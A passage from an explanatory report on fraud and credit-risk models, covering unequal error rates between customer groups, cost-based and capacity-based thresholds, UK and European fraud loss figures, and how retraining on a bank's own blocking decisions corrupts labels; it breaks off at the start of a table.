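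*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical account of why training time matters. It splits the training penalty into a part from the majority group and a part from the minority. It proves that if the minority part is small and changes little as the weights change, the weights that minimise the whole penalty lie very close to those that minimise the majority part alone. Training therefore heads first for a model that ignores the minority, and then has to make a small correction where the slope is almost flat, which can take a long time.

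They illustrate this with a single weight x. The majority's penalty is x²/2, so its best value is 0. The minority's penalty is δ(x − c)²/2, so its best value is c, with a small δ standing for the minority's small influence. The best compromise is

x = δc / (1 + δ)

With δ at 0.01, the best shared weight is only about 1% of the way from the value that best fits the majority to the one that best fits the minority. Starting at −2c with a typical small step, training takes about 525 steps just to reach the majority's value, or about 990 if δ is 0.0001. Even perfect training leaves a single shared weight very near the majority's value. To fit both groups well, a model must be flexible enough to treat them differently.

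Bachoc and colleagues counted how many more passes through the data a model needed to reach 90% accuracy on the minority than to reach 90% overall. On US census records, where the task is to predict high income, they defined the minority as high-income women, who were 3% of the training data. A neural network for tables needed 416% more passes, or more than five times as many. The frauds in group B are also a rare outcome in a small group, but they are far rarer, at 0.1% of applications. On images, with one of ten classes cut to 1% of its normal size, models needed 145% to 450% more passes, and the largest models needed the fewest extra passes. In preliminary tests, XGBoost, a popular kind of boosted trees, also needed more trees to become accurate on the minority than overall.

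Most of these figures measure accuracy on the training data, so they show when a model has learned its few examples from a group but not whether it will recognise new ones. A team that stops training once overall performance levels off may well stop before the model has learned much about group B.

However, longer training can make errors on new cases more unequal. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares the gap in error between two groups under one shared model with the gap under a separate model for each group. Amplification means that the shared model has the larger gap. The analysis covers ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, and a simplified neural network. A shared model could amplify the gap even when both groups were the same size. If it had more parameters than training cases, longer training increased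 the amplification, while smaller models tended to reduce the gap. Amplification was especially strong when there were about as many features as cases, but fraud detection usually has far more cases than features.

Sharing a model can also help the group with poorer data. Subramonian and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green at random and gave the wrong label to 5% of the red ones and 25% of the green ones. Separate models for each colour differed widely in accuracy. One shared model did about equally well on both colours, because it learned patterns from the red digits that also held for the green ones. Whether group B would benefit from its own model therefore depends partly on whether fraud looks different in that group or the bank just has worse data on it.

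### How prevalence ties the error rates together

The invented bank's two groups have the same fraud rate. Real groups often do not, and then a simple identity limits how equal their errors can be. Pombal and colleagues take it from work on reoffending scores by Alexandra Chouldechova. For any group,

false positive rate = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

Multiplying the number of frauds in a group by recall gives the number caught. Multiplying that by (1 − precision) / precision, the number of false alarms for each fraud caught, gives the number of false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the number of legitimate customers gives the group's false positive rate.

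For example, a model might have 50% recall and 10% precision in each of two groups of 10,000 customers, where 1% of the first group and 2% of the second are fraudsters.

| | 1% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 100 | 200 |
| Frauds caught | 50 | 100 |
| False alarms | 450 | 900 |
| Legitimate customers | 9,900 | 9,800 |
| False positive rate | 4.5% | 9.2% |

An honest customer in the second group is about twice as likely to face a false alarm, although the model is equally precise in both groups and catches the same share of fraud in each. A bank could lower the second group's false positive rate by flagging fewer customers in that group, but it would then miss more of the group's fraud. A model that makes any false alarms cannot have the same precision, recall and false positive rate in two groups whose fraud rates differ.

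When groups have the same fraud rate, the identity allows their error rates to be equal, but they need not be. At the invented bank's 2% threshold, group B's lower recall would by itself reduce its false positive rate, but its lower precision (3.5% against 7.7%) raises that rate by more. Group B has about 27 false alarms for each fraud caught, compared with 12 in group A.

### Experiments on a bank's applications

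Pombal and colleagues tested how different kinds of unequal data affect a fraud model. They used the European bank's applications described in the first section, which number more than 500,000. To control the differences exactly, they added an artificial column that placed each applicant in one of two groups, rather than using applicants' real characteristics. In some experiments they also added two artificial features. They generated ten random versions of each set-up.

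They trained six kinds of model on each version: XGBoost and LightGBM (both boosted trees), random forests, single decision trees, logistic regression and a neural network. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each kind, with and without the group column as an input. Every model used one threshold for all applicants, set so that 5% of legitimate applications were flagged. For each version, they then compared error rates between the groups for the model that caught the most fraud, which a bank would probably choose. They counted rates as fair if the smaller was at least 80% of the larger, a rule of thumb from US employment law.

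| Difference between the groups | False positive rate | False negative rate | Simple fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | Equal on average, but varies widely | Equal on average, but varies widely | None needed on average |
| One group has more fraud | Higher in that group | Lower in that group | Hiding the group column worked, and so did equalising fraud rates |
| Fraud is harder to detect in one group | Higher in that group | Higher in that group | Equalising fraud rates could not help, and hiding the group column widened the gap in false positives |

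#### Group size

When the groups were assigned at random in 50/50, 90/10 and 99/1 splits, the models were fair on average, as expected, because the group column had nothing to do with fraud or any other feature. But results for individual versions varied more as the smaller group shrank, and some models were clearly unfair to one group or the other.

A group that makes up one per cent of 500,000 applications has 5,000 applications, about 50 of them fraudulent. If applications arrive evenly, the two test months contain about 12 of those frauds. A model that catches half of such frauds on average could catch anywhere from 3 to 9 of the 12 by chance. A real bank has only one set of data, so it may see a gap between groups that is only noise, or miss one that is real.

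Wang and Russakovsky found similar instability in image models. Retraining from a different random start barely changed accuracy but often changed measured fairness a lot. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported such results without error bars.

A group's size can matter more when groups also differ in other ways. Pombal and colleagues cite a study by Blanzeisky and Cunningham that used entirely artificial data with unequal rates between groups. The fewer records the minority had, the more the models underestimated its rate of positive cases.

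#### Fraud rate and difficulty

When one group had two or four times as much fraud as the other, its honest members were wrongly flagged more often, but a smaller share of its frauds went undetected. Whether the group was worse off therefore depended on which error one counted. The false positive rate is the one that matters to an honest applicant.

Both fixes worked here, but under favourable conditions. The artificial group column was related only to fraud, so once the researchers hid it, a model had little left from which to infer an applicant's group. Real characteristics such as age are related to many other columns, so hiding the column may help much less.

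In the third set-up, the two groups had the same size and fraud rate, but the two extra features revealed fraud much more clearly in one group than in the other. The group with the better-hidden fraud had more false alarms and more missed fraud, as did group B at the invented bank, whose situation was similar. Hiding the group column probably made this worse because the model could no longer learn that the extra features were unreliable for that group. Random forests, the fairest method in the other experiments, were the least fair and the most erratic in this one.

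#### Wrong labels

In the last set of experiments, the researchers falsified some training labels but left the test labels correct. In one version, they relabelled honest applicants in one group as fraudsters until that group appeared to have twice as much fraud. This imitates a bank that treats every applicant it rejects as a fraudster, a mistake that can build up as the bank retrains on its own decisions. Models trained on these labels flagged too many honest members of the group.

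In another version, one group actually had twice as much fraud, and the researchers relabelled some of its frauds as legitimate until the recorded rates matched. Both of the models' error rates then became roughly equal across the groups. The wrong labels helped only because they offset a real difference between the groups, and a bank could not count on that happening.

These experiments used real applications and frauds but artificial groups, which differed largely in one way at a time. This control makes the experiments clear, but it is also their main limit, because in real customer data the differences occur together and nobody knows their size in advance.

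### The public Bank Account Fraud datasets

Outside researchers can study similar effects with the Bank Account Fraud datasets, a public collection of account-opening data from Jesus and colleagues. To protect applicants' privacy, they first added noise to the real records and replaced exact ages and incomes with bands. They then trained 70 versions of a neural network that generates artificial table rows, and used its output to build a base dataset and five variants, each with a million applications. The two groups compared are applicants over 50 and everyone else.

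The researchers trained 100 versions of LightGBM on each dataset without trying to make the models fair, and set the threshold as Pombal and colleagues did.

| Dataset | Group sizes | Fraud rates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77% / 23% | 0.9% / 1.8% | In the best models, false positives over three times as common among older applicants |
| Variant I | 90% / 10% | 1.1% / 1.1% | Many models fairer than on the base data, but results more varied |
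| Variant II | 50% / 50% | 0.4% / 1.9% | About as unfair as on the base data |
| Variant III | 50% / 50% | 1.1% / 1.1%, with fraud easier to detect in one group | More fraud caught, similar unfairness |
| Variant IV | 50% / 50% | 0.3% / 1.7% in training, 1.5% / 1.5% in testing | Less fraud caught than on Variant II |
| Variant V | 50% / 50% | As in Variant III, but the extra clues disappear in testing | Much less fraud caught than on Variant III, and no fairer |

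Variant I fits the finding that group size alone does little harm on average but makes results less stable. Variants IV and V add a risk that appears only over time, when a pattern that differs between groups in the training months changes before the model is used. Fraudsters who learn which clues give them away could cause such a change.

The difference in fraud rates alone does not explain the gap on the base data. By the identity, a group with twice the prevalence and equal precision and recall would have about twice the false positive rate, but the rate for older applicants is more than three times as high. The rest must come from lower precision among older applicants, higher recall, or both. In Variant II, the ratio of fraud rates is nearly five to one, but the gap in false positives was no wider than on the base data, which surprised Jesus and colleagues. Precision often rises with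 prevalence, and in the identity higher precision reduces the false positive rate, so a builder cannot predict the size of the gap from the fraud rates alone.

### Customers with thin credit files

The clearest evidence on real groups comes from lending. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used data on 50 million anonymised consumers to test how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score, predicted default after a mortgage application. To avoid the problem of selective labels, they checked whether applicants, accepted or refused, fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the following two years.

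The score ranked applicants less accurately in disadvantaged groups. Its AUC was 7% lower for ethnic and racial minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest. The researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses and used the credit bureau's income estimates, so they probably put some people in the wrong group.

These gaps are smaller than the one at the invented bank, where the AUC is 92% in group A and 76% in group B, but they still matter. If group B's AUC were 8% lower than group A's, at about 85%, the model would catch 60% of the frauds in group B at the 2% threshold, compared with 74% in group A. It would also flag 11.6% of honest applicants in group B, compared with 9.0% in group A.

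Blattner and Nelson then tested two explanations. A scoring model might fit minorities badly because they are few in the training data or because US law forbids lenders from using group membership in the model. Or the credit records might contain less information about minorities. The researchers built their own logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models from the records of 364,979 applicants, about 23% of whom belonged to minorities. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the smaller group extra weight in training narrowed the gap much.

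Differences in the records explained roughly half of the gap in accuracy between groups. Some people have thin files, with few loans or only a few years of history, and some have only one type of credit or a past default. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, thin files with one or two blemishes were especially hard to assess. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no recorded default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that lenders may report missed payments differently for different groups, and that some people's defaults are harder to predict, for example because their finances are more exposed to sudden shocks.

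For a bank with a group like B, retraining or reweighting may therefore do little if the weakness lies in the features. Better information about those customers would do more. Blattner and Nelson estimate, from a model of the mortgage market, that making scores equally precise for all groups would reduce the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders should have accepted anyway. Otherwise the gap can sustain itself, because people who cannot get credit do not build the records that would make their next score more accurate.

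## What each error costs and where to set the threshold

A lower threshold at the hypothetical bank catches far more fraud but raises thousands of false alarms. To judge whether that is a good trade, the bank needs to know what each kind of error costs, and one cost is harder to find than the other.

### What a missed fraud costs

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, based on data from the trade body's member banks and card companies, puts UK payment fraud in 2025 at £1.28 billion across 4.06 million cases. Dividing losses by cases for each type of fraud gives the average cost of missing one case of that type.

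| Type of fraud (UK, 2025) | Cases | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchases with stolen card details | 3,196,962 | £423.5m | £132 |
| All card fraud, including the row above | 3,775,687 | £594.9m | £158 |
| Card accounts opened in someone else's name | 21,141 | £16.1m | £762 |
| Scams in which the victim sends the money | 248,070 | £576.4m | £2,324 |
| Online, phone and mobile banking fraud | 37,646 | £104.4m | £2,773 |

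The third row is closest to the invented bank's problem. The gap between card and transfer losses is just as wide in Belgium, where the average loss in 2025 was €129 for a card fraud and €2,392 for a fraudulent transfer, according to The Brussels Times' *Fraudulent bank transactions cost Belgians €369 million in 2025* (2026).

UK payment fraud losses reached £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, 8% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses from scams in which the victim sends the money rose by 22% to £316 million, while losses from other fraud fell by 2%.

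UK Finance's totals are gross losses, including money that banks later recover, and they count a scam in the year the bank closes the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so a bank that estimates the cost of missed fraud from this year's claims is partly measuring older frauds. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's payments regulator, instead counted authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which the victim makes the transfer, by the date they happened. It found that the value of scams sent through Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, was about 21% lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023.

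A missed fraud also takes up staff time. To estimate what that costs, a bank is better off adding up its own bills than relying on companies that sell fraud detection, which often claim that each pound stolen costs a business several pounds in all. As a rough check, estimates in the evaluation for the regulator imply that new UK rules on scams added £13 million to £14 million a year to banks' costs for handling claims, settling disputes, reporting and compliance. With roughly 290,000 claims a year, that is about £45 each. The full figure is higher, because this leaves out whatever banks were already spending. The £45 is only 2% of an average scam, but it would add more than a quarter to the cost of a £158 card fraud.

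Some of the harm never appears in a bank's accounts. In a survey by the regulator, 85% of scam victims reported long-term effects, and Frontier Economics points out that repaying the money does not remove the shame and distress.

### Who pays for it

A bank's loss from a missed fraud depends on whether it has to refund the customer. UK banks refund almost all card fraud, but for years they repaid scam victims under a voluntary code that only some banks had joined. Since October 2024, they have had to repay eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. They may deduct up to £100 and may refuse customers who were careless, but neither exception applies to vulnerable people. The rules exclude payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, international payments and most transfers between a person's own accounts.

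The Payment Systems Regulator's dashboard (PSR, 2026) shows that victims got back 88% of eligible losses, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. Banks refused 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. The share of all confirmed scam losses, eligible or not, that banks repaid rose from 54% to 65%.

The rules moved part of the loss from victims to banks, but the banks' total payouts stayed the same because the value of scams fell by about £73 million a year. Banks' other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud. Frontier Economics attributes part of the fall in scams to the rules. It could not isolate their effect, because the rules applied to every bank at once, and losses to international scams on personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

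Changing who pays for fraud seems to have affected how hard banks looked for it. Receiving banks had the most to gain from acting, because they were newly liable for half of the loss. The five firms that received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that received the least cut it by at most 23%. Unusually high rates tend to fall anyway, so the rules cannot account for the whole difference.

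In the rest of Europe, customers bear more of the loss. The EBA and the European Central Bank found that customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost through credit transfers in 2024, mainly because scammers had tricked them into paying. For cards, the customers' share was 38%, but it ranged from 12% to over 87% across countries, according to a summary by the law firm PwC Legal. EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026) reports that customers in Ireland bore €84 million of the €112.7 million lost in 2025.

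### What a false alarm costs

There is no equivalent of the loss tables for false alarms, because nobody files a claim for one. When a bank declines a genuine payment, it loses its fee, the shop may lose the sale, and the customer may start using another card. If the bank sends the payment to a reviewer, it pays for the reviewer's time. If it closes the account, it loses everything it would have earned from that customer.

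The UK evaluation found little harm of this kind, but it had little evidence. Banks' new controls slowed some payments, mainly cryptocurrency and international payments, payments linked to suspected mule accounts (which fraudsters use to move stolen money), and payments by customers who might be vulnerable. Use of Faster Payments kept growing. One payment provider's data suggested that extra approval screens may put some people off completing a payment, but overall completion rates were broadly stable. Frontier Economics estimates that the rules produced a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. This is the fall in fraud minus the banks' costs, and it doesn't count any harm to honest customers whose payments banks delayed.

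A bank can still estimate the cost of a false alarm from its own records. Suppose an employee paid £30 an hour spends ten minutes checking each application the invented bank flags, and one honest applicant in twenty gives up during the check and goes to another bank, losing the invented bank £200 in future profit. Each false alarm then costs £5 in staff time and an average of £10 in lost profit, or £15 in total. If a missed fraud costs £762, the UK average for accounts opened in someone else's name, it costs about as much as 50 false alarms.

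The cost ratio depends heavily on what the bank does with flagged applicants. If it refused them all without a check, each false alarm would cost the full £200, and a missed fraud would cost less than four times as much.

#### When the false alarm is the worse error

The £15 covers only the bank's costs. An applicant who gives up on one bank can usually find another, but a customer whose wages go into a frozen account may miss the rent. If that costs the customer £1,500, the false alarm does twice as much harm as the average fraudulent account, and a bank that counted this harm would want to be fairly sure of fraud before freezing an account. The same applies to any flag that leads to an accusation or stops someone's income, as flags can in welfare investigations.

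Banks have a weak incentive to count such costs because they do not bear them. Some groups also bear more of these costs than others, and Pombal and colleagues warn that biased decisions can restrict a group's access to financial services. Some people interviewed for the UK evaluation worried that payment firms would protect themselves by no longer serving higher-risk customers. Refusing to serve someone never appears as a false alarm in a model's test results.

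### The cost-based threshold

Once both errors have a price, the threshold follows from a short calculation. The computer scientist Charles Elkan set out the standard version in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Let p be the probability that a case is fraud, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed fraud. Flagging the case costs F if it is legitimate, so the average cost is (1 − p) · F. Letting it through costs M if it is fraud, so the average cost is p · M. Flagging is cheaper when p · M is larger than (1 − p) · F, which means when

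p > F / (F + M)

The usual default threshold of 50% is right only if missing a fraud costs as much as flagging a legitimate transaction. The formula leaves out the prevalence of fraud because p already reflects it, provided the model's probabilities are calibrated.

The table gives the threshold for four sizes of loss and three prices for a false alarm.

| Loss if missed | False alarm costs £5 | False alarm costs £50 | False alarm costs £1,500 |
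|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | 20% | 71% | 99% |
| £158 | 3.1% | 24% | 90% |
| £762 | 0.65% | 6.2% | 66% |
| £2,000 | 0.25% | 2.4% | 43% |

When a false alarm costs £5, it is worth flagging a £2,000 payment with a 2% chance of being fraud, but not a £20 payment with a 15% chance. Any single threshold on the probability of fraud gets at least one of these payments wrong. A bank whose payments vary a lot in size should set the threshold by amount, or flag a payment when the expected loss, p · M (the probability of fraud times the amount), exceeds the expected cost of bothering an honest customer.

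#### Checking a whole rule

The formula applies to one case at a time. To judge a whole rule, a bank can compare its false alarms per fraud caught with M / F, the number of false alarms that cost as much as one missed fraud. If a missed stolen-card purchase costs £132 and a false alarm costs £5, M / F is about 26.

Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) puts fraud at about 1 in 10,000 transactions. At that rate, a rule that flagged 1% of genuine payments would raise about 100 false alarms for each fraud, even if it caught every fraud. It would lose money on £132 purchases but save a great deal on £2,324 scams, where it would break even at 465 false alarms per fraud.

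#### Flags that do not stop the fraud

A flag often fails to prevent the loss, though the calculation so far assumes it always does. UK Finance notes that people who believe in an investment scam are likely to pay despite warnings. If a flag prevents only a share s of the losses, the threshold becomes F / (F + s · M). For an average UK scam and a £5 false alarm, the threshold is 0.21% if a warning always works and 0.85% if it works a quarter of the time. A bank with weak warnings should therefore flag less, but it is usually better to improve what happens after the flag.

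#### Whose costs go into the formula

A bank that counts only its own costs will set a different threshold from one that counts everyone's. If a fraudulent transfer is €2,392, the Belgian average, and a false alarm costs €5, a bank that bears the whole loss has a threshold of 0.21% probability of fraud. If customers bear 85% of the loss, as they do for credit transfers across the European Economic Area, the bank loses only €359 and its threshold rises to 1.4%. It would then let through many transfers that it would stop if it bore the whole loss.

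The UK rules increase what a bank loses when it receives scam money. A bank that pays nothing towards the loss has no financial reason to flag any incoming payment. Once it owes half of an average scam, its threshold falls to 0.43% if a false alarm costs £5. Similarly, a bank that ignores the harm false alarms do to honest customers will set its threshold too low for them.

### A lost loan against a lost margin

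In lending, a missed default costs the lender the part of the loan it cannot recover, and a false alarm costs it the profit on a loan that the borrower would have repaid. The best-known set of error costs comes with the German credit dataset, which researchers have used for decades and which covers 1,000 loan applicants, 700 good risks and 300 bad. It sets the cost of accepting a bad risk at 5, the cost of refusing a good one at 1, and the cost of a correct decision at 0.

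By the formula, the lender should refuse anyone with more than a 1 in 6 (16.7%) chance of being a bad risk. Accepting everybody is right for 70% of applicants, compared with 30% for refusing everybody, but at the costs in the table it costs 1,500 instead of 700. A model is therefore useful to this lender only if its errors cost less than 700.

Five to one is only one possible ratio. A lender that earns £400 after funding costs on a £10,000 loan, and loses £6,000 if the borrower defaults, faces a ratio of 15 to 1 and a threshold of 6.25%. A credit card with a high interest rate and a small limit would have a much lower ratio, and so a higher threshold.

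Elkan warns that people often fill in such tables inconsistently because they measure different entries from different starting points. In cash terms, a refused loan earns the lender nothing, a good loan earns 1 and a bad one loses 5, which gives the same threshold of 1 in 6. Entering both a gain of 1 for each good loan and a cost of 1 for each good loan refused counts the same profit twice. The threshold then becomes 2 in 7, or 28.6%, and the lender accepts many borrowers on whom it expects to lose money.

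### Five policies at the invented bank

In this version of the invented bank, everyone has the stronger features that group A had in the previous section. A missed fraud costs as much as 50 false alarms, so the cost-based threshold is 1 / 51, or about 2%. The bank can compare its options by total cost, which is the number of false alarms plus 50 times the number of missed frauds.

| Policy | Flags cases with a fraud probability above | Frauds caught (of 1,000) | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
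|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | – | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Default threshold | 50% | 97 | 48 | 45,200 |
| Cost-based threshold | 2.0% | 745 | 8,900 | 21,650 |
| False positive rate of at most 5% | 3.5% | 639 | 4,950 | 23,000 |
| Review team that can take 2,000 cases | 9.2% | 440 | 1,560 | 29,600 |

The default threshold saves less than a tenth of the cost of having no model. The cost-based threshold saves more than half, or about £425,000 if each false alarm costs £15. Its precision is only 7.7%, so a manager who saw that figure alone might well think the model was broken.

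The 5% ceiling on false positives costs only 6% more than the best policy. Lowering the threshold from there to 2% would catch another 106 frauds and raise about 3,950 more false alarms, or 37 per fraud. That is worthwhile if a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, but not if it costs 20 times as much. Every ceiling on false positives implies a ratio between these two costs, even if nobody has calculated it. At this bank, a 5% ceiling is the cheapest policy if a missed fraud costs 27 times as much as a false alarm. A team that is given a ceiling by the business, as the Feedzai researchers were, can calculate the implied ratio and ask whether the business agrees with it.

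The ratio between the cost of a missed fraud and the cost of a false alarm does not have to be exact. Suppose the bank uses the 2% threshold but a missed fraud really costs as much as 25 false alarms, or 100. In either case, the ratio is off by a factor of two, and the total cost is about 9% higher than with the right threshold. By comparison, the 50% default costs more than twice as much as the best policy. It would be a waste to spend weeks refining the cost of a false alarm from £15 to £17, but a bank should still notice if its checks become so slow that most honest applicants give up.

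### When reviewers can take only so many cases

The cost-based threshold flags about 9,650 applications. If the bank's reviewers can check only 2,000, the extra flags can lead them to miss more fraud. They would find about 155 frauds if they checked flagged cases in no particular order, compared with 440 if they checked the 2,000 highest-scoring cases.

The first application outside that queue has a 9.2% chance of being fraud. Checking it would save about £70 in expected losses and add about £14 in expected false-alarm costs, so the bank is losing money by not employing more reviewers. A team that could take 4,000 cases would catch 573 frauds and reduce the total cost to about 24,800, saving about £71,000 for around 330 hours of extra checks. Raising capacity from 4,000 to 9,650 cases would save only about another £47,000 and take more than 900 hours.

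Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, start from the size of the review team. The user chooses a number b, and the model must catch as many of the rare cases as possible while flagging a share of all cases no larger than b times the prevalence of the rare class. If the prevalence is 1% and the team can review 2,000 of 100,000 applications, b is 2.

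They prove that the best rule divides how common a case's features are among frauds by how common they are among legitimate cases, and flags the case if this ratio exceeds a cutoff. Because review capacity is limited, each review should go to the case that adds the most detected fraud for the capacity it uses, which is always the case with the highest ratio. The cutoff is set so that the flagged cases fill the review queue. At the invented bank, this cutoff is about 10, whereas the rule with the fewest errors would use 99.

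The same rule would also make the fewest errors in an imaginary population with a different prevalence of fraud. For the invented bank's 2,000 reviews, that prevalence is 9.1%. Setting a review capacity therefore has the same effect as raising the model's assumed fraud rate to about nine times the real rate, but the bank can read the capacity off its staffing plan.

#### The test on Taiwanese card defaults

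Fraiman and Fraiman tested the idea on a version of the Taiwanese credit card data with 25,000 clients. They resampled the defaulters to create default rates between 0.5% and 5%. In each run, they trained on 8,000 clients and tested on 10,000. They used random forests, nearest-neighbour models (which classify a client by the most similar past clients) and support vector machines (which separate two classes by the widest possible gap). They did 100 runs, or 30 for the support vector machines.

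Their measure is recall with a penalty. If a model flags more cases than the team can review, they assume the team picks cases at random and reduce recall in proportion. This calculation reduced the 745 frauds above to 155.

With a 2% default rate and room to review three times as many clients as there are defaulters, a random forest scored 0.0016 with its standard threshold and 0.30 with the capacity rule. In a test group of 10,000 clients with 200 defaulters and room for 600 reviews, the capacity rule would find about 60 defaulters, and the standard threshold would find fewer than one. Reviewing 600 clients at random would find 12.

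The paper describes this as a 187-fold improvement, but nearly all of it comes from dropping the default threshold, which no lender with a review team would use. Such a lender would sort clients by score and review the top 600. Fraiman and Fraiman prove that their method is identical to this when the model's scores are already fixed, so a lender that has bought a model and cannot retrain it gets the method's full benefit by setting the cutoff at its review capacity.

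The method has an advantage only when capacity also influences the training. For the nearest-neighbour model, the researchers chose the number of neighbours that caught the most defaulters within the limit. This beat a simple cutoff at every default rate they tried, by the widest margin when defaults were rarest. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because they tuned the competing model for accuracy. They also built a version of the support vector machine that keeps only the training cases that help find defaulters within the limit, and it beat the simple cutoff in most settings. All these results come from one dataset, and the researchers deliberately left the standard models largely untuned.

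#### Capacity and cost together

Using all of its review capacity can raise a bank's total cost. If the invented bank had capacity for 20,000 reviews and used it all, it would catch 872 frauds, but its total cost would be about 25,550, higher than with 9,650 reviews, because the last several thousand checks would mostly inconvenience honest people. A bank should calculate one cutoff from its costs and another from its capacity, then use the higher one.

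The capacity rule also gives every fraud equal weight. A payments team that wants to save the most money should sort its queue by expected loss rather than probability. A £20 payment with a 60% chance of being fraud has an expected loss of £12, while a £2,000 payment with a 5% chance has an expected loss of £100, so the reviewer should open the £2,000 payment first, even though it is probably genuine.

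Fraud also arrives continuously, and a threshold that exactly filled the review queue last month may overflow it this week. Fraiman and Fraiman suggest keeping a running average of the share of cases flagged, with more weight on recent cases, and raising the threshold when the average exceeds capacity or lowering it when there is room. This needs no retraining. But during a wave of fraud, when more cases score highly, the threshold rises and the bank lets through cases it would have checked the week before, unless it adds reviewers.

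## Checking which labels in the data can be trusted

Unlike the invented bank used so far, a real bank learns the true outcome of only some of its cases, often late. It also trains its next model on whatever it recorded about the rest.

### Where fraud labels come from

Fraud labels come from several kinds of event, and some take longer to arrive than others. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, a research agenda from the travel site Booking.com, put the delay at minutes to days for investigations and days to weeks for outside reports. Chargebacks, in which a card issuer reverses a disputed payment, can arrive months later, according to *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a paper on payment risk models.

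| Source of the label | Usual delay | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chargeback | Weeks to months | Payments the cardholder never notices or disputes |
| Customer report | Days to weeks, and much longer for investment scams | Fraud with no victim to report it, such as an account in an invented name |
| Investigation | Minutes to days | Cases nobody chose to investigate, and well-hidden fraud |
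| Block by a model or rule | None | Whether the case was fraud at all |

An investigation can confirm that a case was honest. Without one, a bank records a case as legitimate because nobody has reported it, so a fraud that no one has noticed yet looks the same in the data as an honest case.

Blocking payments causes the opposite problem. *SR-Fraud* (2026), which describes a payment fraud system built on a language model, points out that a missed fraud eventually shows up among completed payments, but if a blocked payment was genuine, nobody finds out.

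Investigators' labels also depend on earlier models, because investigators mostly look at cases that a model has flagged. Agencies that train welfare fraud models on past investigations have the same problem. In a simulated task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on company data, GPT-6 Astra had to find couriers who stole orders. As the prompt recommended, it counted a courier as a thief if an earlier risk engine had deactivated the courier or staff had confirmed a theft. Its model reached an AUC of 0.932 against those labels on later data, but that score mostly measures agreement with past decisions. The agent itself described the labels as proxies in its note.

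### How one model's errors become the next model's labels

Suppose the invented bank flags 5% of honest applicants, as in the previous section, and refuses everyone it flags. It refuses 5,589 of its 100,000 applicants, of whom 639 are fraudsters and 4,950 are honest. It accepts the other 94,411, including 361 fraudsters. If the bank discovers two thirds of those 361 before the next training run, it records 241 of them as fraud and the other 120 as legitimate.

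The true fraud rate is 1%, but the recorded rate depends on how the bank treats the applications it blocked. The recorded rate is 5.8% if the bank records them all as fraud and 0.26% if it leaves them out.

Leaving out rejected applications avoids false labels but removes the most obvious frauds from the training data. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, a study of credit scoring, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) note that logistic regression can cope with this in principle, provided that past decisions depended only on features available to the model. Tree-based models cannot extrapolate beyond the range of their training data. At the invented bank, an application with a score of 4 has an 80% chance of being fraudulent. A tree model trained only on accepted applications, none of which scored above 1.64, would put the chance at 3.5% at most.

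The damage can grow with each retraining. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up as far from the right model as its settings allow. In their example, put in terms of loans, every applicant would repay, and 90% are of one type and 10% of another. The model has one weight, which raises the rare type's score and lowers the common type's by the same amount.

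With complete data, the best weight is zero. But a lender that starts with any weight above zero accepts only applicants of the rare type, and they all repay, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. The lender then confidently refuses 90% of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid, and its records contain no evidence of the mistake.

### Four retrainings on a bank's data

In the Feedzai paper *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a bank keeps retraining a model on its own blocking decisions. They used eight months of real account applications. They trained the first model on three months, used the fourth to choose the model and set its threshold, and tested it on the fifth. They then repeated the process three times, moving each period forward by a month each time.

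In each round after the first, they labelled as fraud every application the previous model had flagged, along with the frauds it had missed. This common practice turns each false alarm into a false fraud label. In every round, they set the threshold so that the model flagged 5% of the applications recorded as legitimate, and measured the false positive rate on the true labels.

For older applicants, the real rate rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. For younger applicants, the paper gives 15% for both rounds, apparently a misprint, because the text describes a threefold rise in the rates. A rise from 5% to 15% would fit, but the paper does not give those figures. The gap between the age groups also widened, and the bank would not have known, because its own data still showed 5%.

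A rise of this size can occur even if the model never gets worse at ranking applicants. Suppose the invented bank's scores stay the same. In the second round, the bank counts everyone it blocked in the first as a fraudster, so it measures false positives only among the other 95% of honest applicants. To flag 5% of those, it has to lower the threshold. The true false positive rate becomes 5% + 4.75% = 9.75%, and after n rounds it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

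| Round | False positive rate the bank sees | True false positive rate | Honest applicants blocked | Frauds caught (of 1,000) | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% | 4,950 | 639 | 11.4% |
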